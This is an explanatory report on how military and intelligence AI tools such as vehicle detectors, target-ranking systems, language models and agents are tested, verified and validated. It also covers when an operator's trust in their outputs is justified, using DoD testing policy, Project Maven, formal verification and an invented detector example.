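# Building Operator Trust in Military and Intelligence AI with Verified and Validated Problem Sets

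## Operators, their AI tools and how the tools are tested

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, combine reports from many sensors, summarise documents and propose plans. The operator is the person who uses such a tool in a mission, such as an imagery analyst, a pilot, a staff officer who drafts a target list or a commander who approves it. The operator must decide whether to act on each output, check it or ignore it, often with little time for checking. One source of evidence for that decision is a problem set, a collection of test problems with reference answers and a scoring rule. A tool's scores on problems that resemble the operator's own work can give the operator a reason to rely on it for one task and double-check it on another. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of tool, what the score measures and who ran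 the test.

Most public evidence on the subject is American. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had about 80,000 AI users in spring 2025 and about 1.5 million a year later. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) attributes these figures to the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. They are the department's own count and do not separate office work from intelligence or combat. Officials also reported 378 distinct uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

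### Four kinds of tool

Object detectors do the narrowest job. They draw a box around each thing in a photograph or video frame that matches a category they have learned, and label it (as a "truck", for example), usually with a confidence score. The operator is typically an imagery analyst who has more footage than time to watch it. The analyst can check an alert fairly easily by looking at the same picture, but a vehicle the detector misses is harder to catch because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

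Systems that fuse data and rank targets combine the outputs of detectors, radar, intercepted signals and written intelligence on one map, then order the possible targets by importance. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes one such system, which outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and recommends a weapons platform and munition for each target. A ranking is harder to score than a detection because two competent officers may rank the same targets differently, and an error in one data feed can move a target up the list without any visible sign.

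Large language models learn from an enormous body of text and can then answer typed requests to summarise a report, translate a message or draft an order. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offers all Department of Defense personnel commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok through a site named GenAI.mil. People often use these models for work that their developers never specifically trained them to do, so the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks testers to find out which tasks a model is reliable for and how well it does each one. The guidebook describes the testing of such models as still in its infancy. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* adds that these models do many tasks and change constantly, unlike older military AI, which does one task and stays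 fixed.

An agent is usually a language model with access to other software, so it can query a database, compare the results and draft a product without a person approving each step. CDAO has launched an "Agent Network" with Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for that region, which is to deploy its initial targeting agents within its first year. Small error rates matter more in a task with several steps than in a single answer. If an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10, assuming independent errors).

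### Project Maven

A single product can combine several of these functions, as Project Maven, the best-known American example, does. It began in April 2017 as an effort to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, its original technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The software now identifies military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report in Newsmax. Palantir says the current version, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, signals intelligence and location data from more than 150 sources. In March 2026 Military Times described it as also using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Palantir maintains that humans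 select and approve the targets. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying the system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. An analyst who doubts its output may therefore have fewer separate systems to compare it with.

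### How a detector learns, and on what data

All four kinds of tool use machine learning. Developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong answers, rather than writing a procedure for recognising a truck. For a vehicle detector, the examples are images in which people have marked every vehicle. Those marks are the ground truth, the reference answers against which developers score the model's output. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the output match the marks as closely as possible. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which have a meaning that a person could identify. An engineer therefore cannot work out how the finished model will behave in snow by inspecting it, so someone has to test it in those conditions.

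The trial needs images that the model has not learned from, because a model can score well on familiar examples by fitting their peculiarities. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their examples as test data and keep them out of training altogether. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests that they may split this reserve again, keeping one part for their own tests and handing another to an outside test organisation. It also asks testers to confirm that the portions are statistically similar, large enough and representative. (Developers use the term "validation data" for yet another portion, which they consult during training to tune the model. That usage is separate from validation as a judgement that a tool suits its intended use.)

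Setting data aside for testing does not help if the whole collection is too narrow. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes sound data from complete data. Data are sound when each example is a legitimate input, and complete when the examples together cover everything the tool might meet. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are difficult to collect and some situations have not happened yet. If every image in the collection shows a dry road in sunshine, the training and test portions will match, but neither will include winter conditions.

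### An invented example: the vehicle detector

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a cell of analysts watches a road network through drone and satellite imagery, and a detector alerts them to possible military vehicles. Its alerts are correct 95% of the time in clear weather, 70% in dust and 40% in snow.

For every 100 alerts, analysts make 5 wasted checks on a clear day, 30 in dust and 60 in snow. A single average hides these differences. If 90% of the alerts in a test came from clear days and the rest from dust, 92.5% would be correct. That figure would be accurate for that mix, but it wouldn't help a cell working through a snowstorm.

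These percentages also leave out the vehicles that the detector never flagged. To count those, suppose that the cell divides one clear day's imagery into 10,000 tiles, and that 120 of them contain exactly one vehicle each. The detector raises 100 alerts. Every tile then falls into one of four groups:

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle present |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | 95 correct alerts (true positives) | 5 false alarms (false positives) |
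| Detector raises no alert | 25 misses (false negatives) | 9,875 correctly left alone (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (95 out of 100, or 95%). Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds (95 out of 120, or about 79%). Accuracy is the share of all tiles on which the detector is right (9,970 out of 10,000, or 99.7%). Accuracy is the highest of the three figures but the least informative, because most tiles are empty. A detector that never raised an alert would still be right on 98.8% of all tiles. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be almost perfectly accurate but useless.

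Improving either precision or recall usually worsens the other. A detector raises an alert when its confidence passes a threshold, which the developers can move. Suppose that a lower threshold lets the detector find 115 of the 120 vehicles but increases the number of false alarms to 80. Recall rises to 96%, and precision falls to 59%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the mission. A cell hunting for a few missile launchers may gladly check 80 empty tiles to avoid missing one, while a cell that passes its alerts straight to a strike planner should not accept that many errors. Some developers combine the two measures into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), which here drops from 0.86 to 0.73 and so favours the higher threshold. But F1 weighs precision and recall equally, and according to the guidebook, commanders in most real missions do not. It recommends that testers ask the people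 who will use the tool which error is worse for their mission, and check that the developers' measure reflects the answer.

Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how many vehicles there are to find. If only 12 vehicles are on the roads, a detector at the original threshold that still finds 79% of them, and still raises a false alarm on about one empty tile in 2,000, will give nine or ten correct alerts and about five false ones. A third of its alerts will be wrong, although neither the weather nor the software has changed. A precision figure means little to an operator unless the tester also states how common the targets were in the test.

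### From developmental to operational testing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) defines the two main stages of testing that US weapon programmes go through. Contractors and the government conduct developmental testing, which gives feedback on a system's design and capabilities before initial production or deployment. It mainly checks whether the system meets its specification. The government alone conducts operational testing, before full-rate production or deployment, to examine whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Policy encourages developmental and operational testers to share data so that they find faults while these are still cheap to fix. The two kinds of check correspond loosely to verification and validation, which have their own exact definitions.

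The vehicle detector could pass developmental testing and fail operational testing. Suppose its specification requires 90% precision on daylight images in clear weather. Developmental testers run it on the reserved images, measure 95% precision and record a pass. Operational testers then give it to working analysts for a month that includes two weeks of snow, when imagery arrives late and the analysts have other duties. The analysts find that most of the alerts are false and stop checking them. The developmental result was correct, but the specification did not cover the conditions in which the analysts work.

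CDAO (2024) divides testing, from the model alone to the working cell, into four frameworks. The first covers the model and its data. The second covers the model's integration into the larger system, including whether the parts work together securely. The third covers the people who use the system, including their workload and trust, and the fourth covers performance in the real operational environment. Testers cannot always begin with the model, because in some systems the government cannot query it separately. In those cases, the Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to probe the complete system for failures typical of machine learning, such as a large change in output after a tiny change in input.

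That sensitivity also undermines a standard method of test planning. Engineers can measure an aircraft's performance at selected speeds and altitudes and estimate the values in between, because they know from physics where its behaviour will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a learned model will fail, and its failures can be scattered between the conditions the testers chose. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and deliberately searching for failures to find the worst case.

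### The offices involved

Three Pentagon offices recur in the public record on AI testing:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of AI, houses the Maven Smart System and publishes guidance on testing.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees operational testing and by law approves the operational test plans of major acquisition programmes.
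- The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial technology into the military, and in March 2026 it asked companies for AI benchmarks and software to run them, as Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports.

CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official statement that the office's programmes continue under the new name. Most documents on testing still use the old name. The Army, Navy and Air Force, which have their own test organisations, do most of the testing.

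CDAO and DIU both now answer to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sets policy for developmental testing. So the official responsible for getting AI into use quickly also oversees its early testing. DOT&E is outside that arrangement, but it has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, and staffing had recovered only to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises a GAO audit. The office also lost two directorates, one of which handled emerging technologies. The number of programmes under its oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled programmes. GAO found a higher risk that systems reach troops with undocumented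 shortfalls, but no confirmed case of this.

Test oversight is thinnest for the department's fastest programmes. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a rapid acquisition route that skips some traditional steps, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require it to oversee such programmes. For AI, the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the department would treat obstacles in testing as operational risks, and that he gave a special team the authority to waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy of the same month also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for an operational test with real users before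 deployment.

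## What verification and validation mean for a learned system

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated specification. Validation means checking that it serves its intended use under the conditions of that use. Accreditation is an authority's official decision that the system is acceptable for a named use. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Even verification is hard to complete for a system that learned its behaviour from examples.

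### The standard definitions

The Department of Defense defines verification and validation for models and simulations in *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024). Verification determines that a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines "the degree to which" it accurately represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is a named authority's decision, based on the evidence from both. The instruction also requires a record of the version examined, the intended use, the acceptance criteria and the known limitations.

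These definitions apply to AI tools only by analogy, because a tool such as a vehicle detector is used to answer questions about the world, not to imitate it as a flight simulator does. IEEE 1012, a standard for systems, software and hardware from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, fits AI tools more directly. Under that standard, verification provides objective evidence that a product conforms to its requirements at each stage of development. Validation provides evidence that the product solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. Both documents scale the amount of verification and validation to the stakes, which IEEE 1012 does through four "integrity levels" that depend on how serious a failure would be.

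The invented vehicle detector shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose its specification requires 90% precision on military vehicles in clear daylight images and an alert within two minutes of an image's arrival. Testers confirm that it meets both requirements, so it passes verification. However, the analysts want a warning when the enemy resupplies its front line, and the enemy carries ammunition in civilian lorries. The people who labelled the training images followed instructions to treat civilian lorries as background, so the detector ignores the convoy, as specified, and fails validation. Higher precision on the same labels would not help, although an authority might still accredit the detector for another use, such as counting armoured vehicles at known bases.

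### The "validation set" in machine learning

Developers use validation data for a different purpose, which is to tune the model. They try several settings, compare the resulting models on these data and keep the best one. The data come from the same population as the training data, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the operational testing of AI.

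Choosing the candidate with the highest score makes that score too optimistic. Suppose that developers compare 20 candidate detectors, each of which is correct on 90% of its alerts in the long run, and score each on 100 alerts. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 95% by luck alone. A vendor who says that a detector "validated at 95%" may be reporting that score, which tends to overstate the detector's precision and does not show that the detector suits an analyst's work.

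### Why ordinary verification falls short

Engineers verify conventional software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, reading the code, and running it on cases that exercise its branches. These methods are sufficient even for older AI that follows rules written by people, according to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, which addresses machine learning separately.

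The specification of a learned component is partly its data. For a detector of military vehicles, no document defines "military vehicle" precisely enough for a programmer to turn it into code. The working definition is the set of labels that annotators gave the training images. If half the annotators labelled burnt-out tanks as military vehicles and half did not, the detector will learn some mixture of the two policies, and no written requirement will show which is correct.

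An engineer also cannot review the detector's rules, because nobody wrote them. Even a training program without mistakes can produce a faulty detector. The Department of Defense manual warns that the same training inputs can produce different models on different runs. Testers therefore have to verify one particular trained version, and they have to verify again after retraining, even if the data and code are unchanged.

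Exhaustive testing is also impossible. A control panel with ten three-position switches has 59,049 settings, and a computer can try all of them. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.2 million brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has nearly three million digits. Testers can instead cover combinations of conditions. Five kinds of weather, four seasons, three times of day and six types of terrain make 360 combinations, a manageable number. But each combination still contains far more images than anyone could try, and a learned model can fail on one image and succeed on a nearly identical one.

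### What testers can still verify

Testers can use ordinary checks on much of the surrounding system. For the data, they can check where each image came from, when a sensor took it, whether any test image also appears in the training set, and whether a sample of the labels follows the written marking instructions. These checks can establish that the developers used the data they claim to have used, but not that the data were enough. Checking whether the test problems themselves are sound requires separate methods.

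Interfaces have exact specifications, so testers can test them like any other software. They matter more than usual here because a learned component rarely stops with an error message when it receives bad input. If the detector is built to read the red value of each pixel first and another program sends the blue value first, the detector will still draw boxes, but they will be worse. The same applies to map coordinates in the wrong format.

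Testers can also measure timing, provided they use the computers on which the tool will run in the field. Developers often compress a model to fit a smaller machine, which can change its answers as well as its speed. The Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to consider this effect. A simple check is to run the original and compressed detectors on the same images and examine every alert on which they differ.

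Testers can also measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. They might brighten an image by 2%, shift it by one pixel or add faint noise, and count how often an alert appears or disappears. None of these changes affects whether a truck is present, so any change in the alert is a fault, and testers can find it without knowing the right answer. The method misses consistent errors, so a detector that always mistakes a certain barn for a missile launcher will pass.

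### What a formal proof covers

Testing a thousand small changes to an input still leaves the changes between them untested. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a property holds for every input in a defined region. The best-known example for neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) then tested whether they could prove properties of those networks.

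Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right) and selects the one with the lowest score. The network has 300 units, each of which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an analyst fixes which units pass their numbers on and which give zero, the network becomes linear arithmetic, which a computer can solve exactly. But 300 units have 2^300 such patterns (about 2 × 10^90), far too many to check one by one, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

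Reluplex searches for a counterexample, meaning an input for which the network violates a required property. One property is that the network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. Reluplex showed that no counterexample exists in any of the 42 networks to which the researchers applied this property. Another property is that "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples to this in 35 of 36 networks. Some proofs did not finish within the time limit.

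The successful proof is stronger than any number of flight tests within its region, but it does not cover anything outside that region, such as an aircraft at 1,900 feet. It also assumes that the five numbers are correct, so it does not cover a faulty distance sensor. It concerns a single advisory rather than the whole encounter, in which the pilot or autopilot must respond and the other aircraft may turn. People who understand air traffic must still judge whether "never advise clear of conflict here" is the right rule.

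Two obstacles prevent a similar proof that the vehicle detector finds trucks. The lesser one is size, since each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and some vision models have hundreds of millions. Entrants in the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition have since handled much larger networks than those in ACAS Xu. The greater obstacle is stating the property to be proved. "Straight ahead and close" translates into limits on a distance and an angle, but nobody knows how to express "this picture contains a military truck" as limits on 1.2 million brightness values. Proofs for image models therefore mostly establish a narrower property, that the answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small stated amount. Such a proof covers every change within that limit, while testing covers only a sample, but the unchanged answer may still be wrong. The Department of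 Defense guidebook accordingly recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests.

### Validation for a stated use

None of these checks can establish that a tool is valid in general, because a tool can be valid only for a particular use. The Department of Defense instruction requires a "specific intended use" to state the class of problems, how the user will apply the tool and what kind of output it gives. For the detector, the statement might be "Alert analysts to possible military vehicles on paved roads in the southern desert, from daylight satellite images, with an analyst checking every alert before it enters a report."

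Suppose the cell moves to a northern forest. The software has not changed, so the checks on its interfaces and timing still hold, as would a proof about small pixel changes in the same images. The precision figure no longer has any basis, because trees hide parts of the road, the vehicles are painted differently and the detector has never seen either. Someone has to validate the detector again for the new theatre. The instruction lets evaluators consider a simulation's use history and past accreditations when deciding whether to reuse it. By analogy, the desert record could help them decide what to test first, but it could not replace the test.

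A system's use can also change while the cell stays in the same place. The first validation relied on an analyst to remove the 5 false alarms in every 100 alerts. If the cell starts sending alerts straight to a strike planner, the images and the detector's precision stay the same, but no analyst removes those false alarms.

### What the Pentagon requires and what it advises

The Department of Defense manual, in effect since December 2024, is the most binding of the department's documents on testing AI. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing (which examines how well systems survive attack and how lethal they are). Besides the validation set, it distinguishes three kinds of dataset:

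- Training data may be real or synthetic. Nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
- Test data measure the finished model. Developers and testers share them so that both evaluate it consistently.
- Independent test data must have no example in common with the other sets, and testers may not share them with the developers. They must represent operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include conditions that the training data lacked.

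The independent set comes closest to a problem set an operator could rely on. The manual also requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and to appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test sets. The test strategy must include a "model card", a short document on the model's capabilities and limits, and a similar "data card" for each dataset. It must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may call for new tests. Operational testing "may include" testing the model on its own, but it must test the model inside the complete system and evaluate how well users can recognise unexpected behaviour.

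Simulated test conditions need their own validation. If testers generate artificial snow scenes for the detector, the manual refers them to the instruction on simulations and to a companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024). Under the instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for simulated terrain.

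The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 advises developmental testers to join a project from the start and make sure its requirements are testable. A requirement such as "detects vehicles reliably" would need to be replaced with something like "finds 80% of vehicles longer than four metres on paved roads in cloudless daylight images". The guidebook also recommends that testers share early results with the people deciding how units will use the tool, because a weakness in the model may be easier to handle by changing the procedure than by retraining.

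CDAO's four frameworks, published in May 2024, are also advisory. They set out what a test strategy should consider, and CDAO presented them as a way to build trust in AI. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* adds questions that programme staff can ask themselves, including whether their metrics suit both the task and the operational context, and what would lead them to retire the tool.

All of these documents appear to remain current, though the evidence predates CDAO's renaming in autumn 2026. In July 2026, the official list in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still showed Manual 5000.101 without amendment, and CDAO's site still offered all four frameworks. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the guidebook as of June. New policy may follow, because the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee of senior officials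 to formulate the department's approach to evaluating AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

Even a current manual may not apply to a given tool. The Department of Defense manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. It covers the vehicle detector but not the language models on GenAI.mil or agents built on them. The guidebook leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to a later edition. DOT&E can also approve exceptions for systems it oversees, and the waiver powers created in January 2026 extend to testing rules not set by statute.

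KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 review for which GAO surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. These answers suggest that some teams build these tools without a settled plan for checking them in use. They do not measure compliance with the testing rules, because GAO asked about a 2021 memo rather than the manual and some projects were at an early stage.

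### An assurance case for the detector

An assurance case combines test results, data checks and proofs, each of which supports a different part of the conclusion that a tool is fit for its use. It consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Safety engineers have long used assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to collect evidence and develop a rationale for performance across the whole range of operating conditions, though it does not require an assurance case by name.

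Take one small claim about the detector: "On clear days over this road network, at least 90% of alerts are correct." Suppose that testers scored 400 alerts from clear days and found 380 correct, or 95%. That result supports the claim only if several other things are also true, and the assurance case lists them:

| What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The cell runs the version that testers scored | The two files match exactly, and 500 images give the same alerts on the cell's own computers |
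| The detector had not seen the test images | A search found no duplicates in the training data |
| The reference answers are correct | Two analysts labelled each image separately, and a third settled disagreements |
| The test images resemble the cell's clear days | Camera angle, resolution, season and number of vehicles are similar |
| The score exceeds 90% by more than chance would explain | 380 of 400 alerts were correct |

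A reviewer looking for flaws in the argument asks how the testers decided which days were clear. They picked cloudless days from the weather records and then dropped every image in which dust blurred the road. The cell uses the weather records alone, so its "clear" days include dusty ones, on which only 70% of alerts are correct. If a quarter of the alerts on "clear" days come from dusty images, overall precision falls to about 89% (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 70), and the claim is false. The test results were all accurate, but nobody had compared dust in the fourth row. The testers can either limit the claim to days without dust, provided the analysts can recognise them, or include dusty images and accept the lower figure.

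Assurance cases have failed badly when nobody looked for such faults. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. People may make the same assumption about an AI tool that has a good record in one theatre when it is moved to another.

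## When an operator's trust is justified

An assurance case may satisfy the authority that accredits a detector, but the analyst still has to decide what to do with each alert. People use "trust" for several parts of that decision. Trustworthiness is how well the tool performs a given task under given conditions. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the tool. Reliance is whether the operator acts on an output, checks it or ignores it.

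Researchers have proposed more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology (Razin and Alexander, 2024, in *Developing AI Trust*). In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See give a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that automation will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if it fails. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An analyst may trust the detector and still check its alerts because her commander requires it, or distrust it and act on an alert because she has no time to check.

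An operator's trust must also be about something specific. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) treats all trust in AI as trust that a particular "contract" will hold, meaning some stated or implied behaviour in a given context. An operator who trusts that at least nine in ten of a detector's alerts are correct on clear days over a particular road network is relying on a claim that is either true or false, whereas "I trust the detector" is too vague to test.

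### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the usual terms for the two main failures of reliance. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the ship's automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

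False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the target was. The hypothetical vehicle detector has this problem in a quiet sector with 12 vehicles, where about a third of its clear-day alerts are false. Analysts who stop looking at the alerts as a result will also miss the correct ones.

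### Calibrated trust and justified trust

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's actual trustworthiness. One way to measure it is to ask an analyst how many of the next 100 alerts she expects to be correct. For the vehicle detector, a well-calibrated analyst would answer about 95 in clear weather, 70 in dust and 40 in snow. An analyst who answered 92, 90 and 88 would have noticed that the weather matters but would greatly underestimate how much. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a large change in the tool's capability produces only a small change in trust.

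They also distinguish two kinds of specificity. Trust has temporal specificity if it follows changes in the system's capability from one moment or situation to the next, such as when snow arrives. It has functional specificity if it differs between the parts of a system. The Maven Smart System combines detection, target ranking and a language model, so an analyst with good evidence about its detections has learned little about its rankings.

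Justified trust is calibrated trust that rests on evidence the operator has good reason to accept. The National Academies study for the Air Force uses a similar term, "justified confidence", for certainty based on direct evidence from design and operational tests. It describes building this confidence as a continuous process that users never finish.

### Right to rely, for a bad reason

Suppose an analyst acts on the detector's clear-day alerts because the screen looks modern and responds quickly. She expects about 95 in 100 to be correct, and she happens to be right. She makes the same decisions as a colleague who has studied the test results.

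Jacovi and colleagues would call her trust unwarranted, because they consider trust warranted only if a change in the tool's ability would cause the trust to change. If an overnight update cut the detector's precision to 80% but left the screen unchanged, she would carry on as before. Her trust matched the tool's ability by coincidence, so it wasn't calibrated either. Trainers could test for this problem during an exercise by putting a deliberately weakened detector behind the same screen and seeing whether analysts start to check more alerts.

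Trust can also be calibrated without being justified. Another analyst might rely on a rating that the vendor publishes each month. If the vendor is honest, the analyst's trust will match the tool's reliability, but he has little reason to believe a company that profits from a high rating. A rating from an independent test office would give him a better reason, even if he never read the full report. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a non-expert can gain warranted trust through an expert's opinion, although he then has to judge whether the expert deserves trust.

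Good evidence can go out of date without the operator knowing. If someone updates a detector without telling the analyst who uses it, she is behaving reasonably when she relies the next morning on the sound test results she has read. Her trust is no longer justified, however, because those results came from the earlier version. The fault lies with whoever changed the detector without telling her.

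### Right to distrust a tool with a good average

The detector was tested mostly on clear days, and 92.5% of its alerts were correct. An analyst in a snowbound cell refuses to act on its alerts. His commander, who has seen the 92.5% average, accuses him of disuse.

The analyst is right to distrust the tool in snow, because only 40% of its alerts are correct in those conditions. His distrust has temporal specificity, meaning that it tracks changes in the tool's reliability, while the commander's trust does not. Jacovi and colleagues treat the context as part of the contract, and they consider distrust warranted only if the tool's inability to keep the contract caused it.

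Whether his distrust is justified therefore depends on his reasons. Suppose he has checked ten snow alerts and found six false. If the 92.5% average applied in snow, six or more false alerts in ten would occur about 3 times in 100,000 (assuming independent errors), so even this small sample is strong evidence that it doesn't apply. But if he distrusts the detector because he dislikes computers, he will ignore it in June as well, and the commander's accusation will be correct.

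Even if the operator is right to distrust the alerts, checking them may be worth the time, because four in ten are real vehicles.

### The reliance rule

The choice depends on the stakes as well as on the chance that an alert is correct. Let *p* be that chance, *B* the gain from acting on a correct alert and *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. An analyst who acts on every alert without checking gains, on average per alert:

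*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above zero only when *p*(*B* + *C*) is greater than *C*. The rule is therefore to act without checking only when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. The detector meets this threshold in clear weather, at 95%, but not in dust, at 70%, or in snow, at 40%.

Passing the threshold makes acting unchecked better than doing nothing, but checking first may be better still. Suppose that a check costs *K* and catches every false alert. An analyst who checks first then gains *pB* − *K* per alert. The table gives the average result per alert, in units of *B*, for a cheap check and an expensive one:

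| Conditions | Act without checking | Check first (*K* = 0.2) | Check first (*K* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (95% correct) | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.35 |
| Dust (70% correct) | −2.00 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Snow (40% correct) | −5.00 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

If checking has little downside, the analyst should check every alert, whatever the weather. If it has a large downside, perhaps because the vehicle may drive away first, she should act at once on clear-day alerts, check alerts in dust and ignore the detector in snow.

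The rule leads to bad decisions if the analyst uses the wrong value of *p*. The 92.5% average is above the threshold, so an analyst who used it in snow would act on alerts without checking them and lose 5*B* per alert. The number of targets also affects *p*. In the quiet sector, a third of alerts are false, so the detector falls below the 90% threshold even on a clear day.

Analysts should not have to choose *B* and *C*, because these values express how bad a mistake would be. That judgement is for the commander and, ultimately, for law and policy. If an alert could lead directly to a strike on civilians, *C* might be 99 times *B* or far more. The threshold would then be at least 99%, which the detector does not reach in any weather. Orders may also require a check regardless of the threshold. The rule does not help with missed vehicles, because they produce no alert to act on.

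### The argument for problem sets

To apply the rule, an analyst needs a value for *p*. The detector's own confidence score will do only if someone has compared such scores with the correct answers. Nor can she judge the detector by following its reasoning, as she might with a colleague. Jacovi and colleagues point to another source of trust, which is the tool's external behaviour, in the way that a patient might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Trust of this kind is in essence trust in the evaluation. The case for using a problem set therefore rests on four premises:

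1. The problems represent the operator's tasks and conditions.
2. The scores are precise enough to support a claim about the tool.
3. The fielded tool, in an operator's hands, behaves as the tested one did.
4. Operators learn the results and rely on the tool accordingly.

If all four are true, the operator's trust is justified for the tasks and conditions the problems represent. If any is false, the tool may still be good, but its scores do not give the operator sufficient reason to rely on it.

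The Patriot air-defence system shows how such an argument can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three friendly aircrew. Patriot was an older automated system rather than a learned model, but Razin and Alexander use it as a warning for AI testers, and their account is relevant to most of the argument's premises.

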